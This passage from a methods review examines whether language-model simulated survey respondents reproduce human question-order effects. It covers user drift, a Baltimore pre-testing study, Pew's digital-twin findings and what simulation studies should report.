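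These models are now several generations old, so the figures are not a guide to current systems. Tjuatja and colleagues also compared the models with general trends from earlier research rather than with people answering the same altered questions. Their design is still worth copying because it checks whether a model's answers stay the same when people's answers do.

Insensitivity to question order would make a model easier to use when a researcher needs a battery of questions to get accurate answers, because the order of the battery wouldn't change the answers. The researcher would still have to show that the answers are accurate.

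### Does a matching effect show human-like judgment?

A model can match the direction of a human effect by chance. If its answers shifted at random, it would match the sign of one marginal order effect half the time and the signs of both effects in a pair a quarter of the time. One matching pair is weak evidence. Matches on five out of five pairs would be much stronger evidence, because the probability of that result from random shifts is 1 in 1,024.

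Even repeated matches need controls, because a model whose answers shift with nearly any change to the prompt will sometimes shift where people's answers do. In the study by Tjuatja and colleagues, the base version of Llama 2 70B came closest to the human pattern, but typos or scrambled letters also changed its answers significantly in the question sets for three of the five biases. In the abortion experiment, the natural control is the question about a serious birth defect, because people's answers to it barely depend on order.

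Another check is whether a model reproduces the link between strength of opinion and sensitivity to question changes. Tjuatja and colleagues cite earlier research in which changes to a question affected people with firmer opinions less. In seven of their nine models, they found no relation between how evenly a model's answers were spread and how much an alteration moved them. The other two, Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, showed a weak relation in the same direction as in people. The same check would suit the YouGov experiment on party ratings, where order affected firm supporters less than people who only leaned toward a party. Reproducing that difference as well as the average shift would be stronger evidence that a model simulates respondents than matching the average shift alone.

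Checking a model's percentages against a poll doesn't show a researcher anything about its order effects, because matching people's opinions is separate from matching how they respond to altered questions. Tjuatja and colleagues scored how closely each model's answers to the original questions resembled those of Pew's respondents. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct had almost the same score but responded very differently to the altered questions. Llama 2 70B did best both at matching opinions and at responding to the alterations as people do, so the two can go together, but nine models are too few to estimate a correlation with any confidence.

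The strongest reason for caution is that a model can also match the human effect through repetition or recall of the published experiment. A match is evidence of human-like judgment only to the extent that the test of the model rules out these explanations.

### Two question orders may describe two different people

A model can also produce an order effect without any simulated person changing an answer. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Intervention* that changing the prompt in a simulated experiment can change who the respondent seems to be.

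In an experiment on people, participants' ages and pasts are fixed before the researcher assigns them to a version of the questionnaire, and nothing in it can change those traits. But a persona prompt specifies only a few traits, and the model fills in the rest from everything in the prompt, including the part the researcher is varying.

Lin and colleagues give the example of a model simulating a 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health-coaching programs. The first discusses exercise in technical terms, and the model may respond as a serious athlete would. The second uses more general terms, and the model may respond as someone less active. If the simulated man is more satisfied with the second program, that program may be better, or the man in that conversation may just be easier to please. Lin and colleagues call this change in the simulated person user drift, and report evidence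 of it in several major families of open and proprietary models.

The difference can be written as two averages. For people, the result under question order *a* is

average answer = sum over all types of person of (that type's answer in order *a* × that type's share of the population)

For a model, the last term becomes the share of each type of person *that order a implies*. If these shares differ between orders, the average can change even when every type would answer the same way in both.

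Suppose a persona prompt doesn't mention party. In this invented example, simulated Democrats call Clinton honest 90% of the time and simulated Republicans 20% of the time, regardless of question order:

| | Implied Democrats | Implied Republicans | "Yes" to Clinton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton first | 50% | 50% | 55% |
| Clinton second, after Gore | 60% | 40% | 62% |

The simulation's marginal order effect is +7 points, the same as Gallup found in people. It arises because the question about Gore makes the simulated respondent more likely to be a Democrat, not because any respondent reconsiders Clinton.

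A committed answer gives the model legitimate information about the person. Someone who has just called Gore honest is more likely to be a Democrat in a real poll too. The overall mix of people should still stay the same once the researcher weights the conversations with a first "yes" and a first "no" by how often each occurs, as Kang's calculation does. If the researcher instead writes the same first answer into every conversation, this balance is lost, and the design may lead them to compare different implied people.

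Lin and colleagues detect drift with a negative control, a question about something the experiment could not have changed in a real person, such as race. In a split-ballot test, the researcher could add a question of this kind after the second answer in both orders. For Clinton and Gore, a past vote would be more informative than race alone, because it is fixed and closely tied to the answers. The researcher then compares the two distributions using the total variation distance:

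distance = ½ × sum over all answers of |share in one order − share in the other|

If the control question recovered the implied parties in the example, the distance would be ½ × (0.10 + 0.10) = 0.10, so 10% of the simulated sample would have to change party to make the two groups match. Two batches with the same question order will also differ slightly by chance, so the researcher needs to run such batches to know how large a distance to ignore. The control question can also have an order effect, so it should be about a fact, not an opinion.

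The remedy is to put the missing trait into the persona. Lin and colleagues ask simulated respondents about the trait after each version of the experiment, pool the answers, draw one at random for each persona, and rerun both versions with that answer fixed. This reduced bias substantially when the trait was directly relevant to the experiment, but adding less relevant traits helped inconsistently and sometimes made the bias worse. Drift would be the likely explanation for the Clinton effect if the effect disappeared once every persona had a stated party and past vote. Otherwise, the researcher could look for another cause with more confidence.

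A shift due to drift is still a question-order effect in the model's answers. Someone predicting the results of a fielded survey might not care about the cause as long as the predictions stayed accurate. Drift is a bigger problem in a pre-test, where it could lead researchers to see a problem that no real sample would have. A shift caused by drift is also not evidence that the model is reconsidering an opinion as a person would.

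### The case for limited use

The best recent evidence for simulated pre-testing comes from *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* In this study, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) used the Baltimore Area Survey, an annual survey of residents of the city and the surrounding county. They built one simulated respondent from each of the 1,271 people in the 2025 survey, giving GPT-4.1 the person's demographic profile and 258 earlier answers. GPT-4.1 then answered 22 questions that were planned for 2026 and had not been in the 2025 survey. They registered the results as predictions in July 2026, before the new survey began, so GPT-4.1 could not have memorised the human answers.

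Bafna and colleagues ranked the 22 questions, for example from the lowest average answer to the highest, and compared the model's ranking with that of the 1,161 people who took the 2026 survey. They did not ask the simulation for exact percentages. A rank correlation of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The last column shows how well two random halves of the human sample agreed, which indicates how much of the human ranking is noise.

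| What the ranking is based on | Model and people | Two halves of the human sample |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Spread of answers | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Difference between city and county residents | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Difference between Black and White residents | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Difference between full-time workers and the unemployed | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Difference between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 |

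The model met the preregistered standard on four of the six rankings, failing on the spread of answers and on ideology. For the average answer, two simple statistical predictions from the 2025 answers had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.19, so the model added information beyond those predictions. Questions that the survey had already asked in 2024 don't explain the result either, because the correlation for the average answer rose to 0.80 when Bafna and colleagues left them out, although only 12 questions remained.

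They recommend using simulations to choose which questions to pilot with humans, not to replace the pilot. That seems reasonable for the properties they tested, but they did not test question order. They put all the new questions into one prompt as a battery, so earlier questions may have influenced the answers to later ones.

Other results suggest that order effects would be harder to predict. The model's average answers had a median error of 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a yes-or-no question that would be 6 percentage points, nearly as large as Clinton's order effect. Some of the error would cancel when a researcher subtracts the answers in one order from those in the other, but the study doesn't show how much. A researcher deciding whether to rearrange a questionnaire also needs to know how large the order effect is, and the model was better at predicting which group would score higher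 than by how much. When Bafna and colleagues ranked the questions by the size of the group difference, ignoring its direction, only the city-county ranking was significantly related to the human one.

Their design would still be an excellent test of order effects. Pollsters already rotate many similar questions, so a researcher could register the predicted marginal order effects for 20 or 30 new pairs before the interviews start, then compare them with the results. The answers could not have been in the model's training data, and the human data would cost little extra.

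The researcher would have to allow for noise in the human results, as Bafna and colleagues did by splitting their sample. With 500 people per order, a marginal order effect has a standard error of about 3 points. If the true effects had a standard deviation of 5 points across question pairs, even perfect predictions would correlate at only about 0.86 with the measured effects, since 5 / √(5² + 3²) = 0.86.

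### The case against replacing people

Pew tested whether simulated respondents could replace real ones, and *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Chapekis, Lau et al., 2026) concludes that they can't. Pew used digital twins, which are models that answer in place of particular real people, using information about them. The twins estimated public opinion poorly and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* adds that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to give nearly unanimous answers to some questions.

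Near-universal answers are a particular problem for order experiments. If 97% of simulated respondents say yes when a question comes first, an earlier question can't raise that share by more than 3 points. This limit applies even if the sample contains a thousand different personas. Exaggerated group differences are also a problem, because order effects vary between groups. In the YouGov experiment, rating the other party first lowered Republicans' ratings of their own party more than it lowered Democrats' ratings of theirs. A simulation that misrepresents Republicans could get the overall order effect wrong even if it reproduced order effects well for everyone else.

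The Baltimore study found much the same weakness, with simulated and real distributions differing significantly on 20 of its 22 questions. For example, 85% of simulated residents walked "a few times a week", compared with 16% of real ones. The simulated residents also knew too much, with only 4% knowing nothing about a neighbourhood called Homeland, compared with 56% of real residents. Pew and Bafna's team agree that simulated percentages are unreliable, but differ mainly in what they want from a simulation.

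Predicting individuals is harder still. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared people with their digital twins in 19 preregistered studies covering 164 outcomes. Each twin had access to its person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, but the average correlation between the twin's answers and the person's was only 0.20. Simulating a marginal order effect doesn't require accuracy about individuals, since the effect compares totals. But the part-whole experiments depend on how a person's answers relate to each other, so the weak correlation between twins and people is more worrying there.

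Adding more simulated respondents won't solve these problems. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* describes a simulation that came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result, but we should expect the same result if the error comes from the model. An order experiment with 5,000 personas could likewise give a very precise estimate of an order effect that differs from the human one.

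Verasight's simulation pulled every party group toward an even split, while Pew's twins exaggerated group differences. The direction of the error evidently depends on the system, so researchers can't correct for it with one general rule.

Pew does not use simulated opinion in its own polling: "Real people, not machines, answer our surveys" (Deane, 2026, *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*). The evidence supports that policy for any survey meant to estimate what the public thinks, whether the estimate includes order effects or tries to avoid them. The evidence is less informative about using models to pre-test surveys for order problems. This use is largely untested, and a model could get the percentages wrong and still identify the question pairs affected by order.

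### What a simulation study should report

AAPOR, the American Association for Public Opinion Research, has a task force that examines AI in surveys through the lens of total survey error, an approach that considers every stage at which a survey can go wrong. Question order is one source of such error in people, and in models it interacts with choices that human surveys don't have. Readers need at least the following details to judge a result:

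- The presentation mode and, if earlier answers stay in the conversation, whether the model, a real respondent or the researcher supplied them.
- The exact question order, including any questions that come before the pair of interest. In a battery, this means the whole prompt.
- The results in both orders, separately for each question, along with the joint answers, so that others can calculate correlations and the rate of disagreement.
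- The results under each label mapping, and how many answers were nearly certain.
- A human split-ballot benchmark with the same wording, answer options and order, or a plain statement that none exists.

Most of this takes little effort. Rerunning a simulation with the questions reversed takes minutes, and even a researcher with no interest in order effects can use the second run to check whether the main finding depends on how the prompt is arranged. Studies that use personas should add a negative-control question to both runs to check whether the simulated people stay the same when the order changes.

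The human benchmark is the expensive part, and it needs its own margin of error. The difference between the model's order effect and the human one has a standard error of

√(standard error of the human effect² + standard error of the model effect²)

In the Gallup poll, the human effect for Clinton is +7 points, with a standard error of about 3. Models with effects of exactly +1 and +13 would each be two standard errors away, so this poll alone is barely enough to distinguish either from a perfect match. Researchers should therefore decide in advance how close counts as a match, and choose benchmarks large enough to detect a mismatch. The abortion questions are a good starting point because the 14 samples from Stark and colleagues, including two from Germany with almost identical shifts, provide a much stricter test than a single poll.
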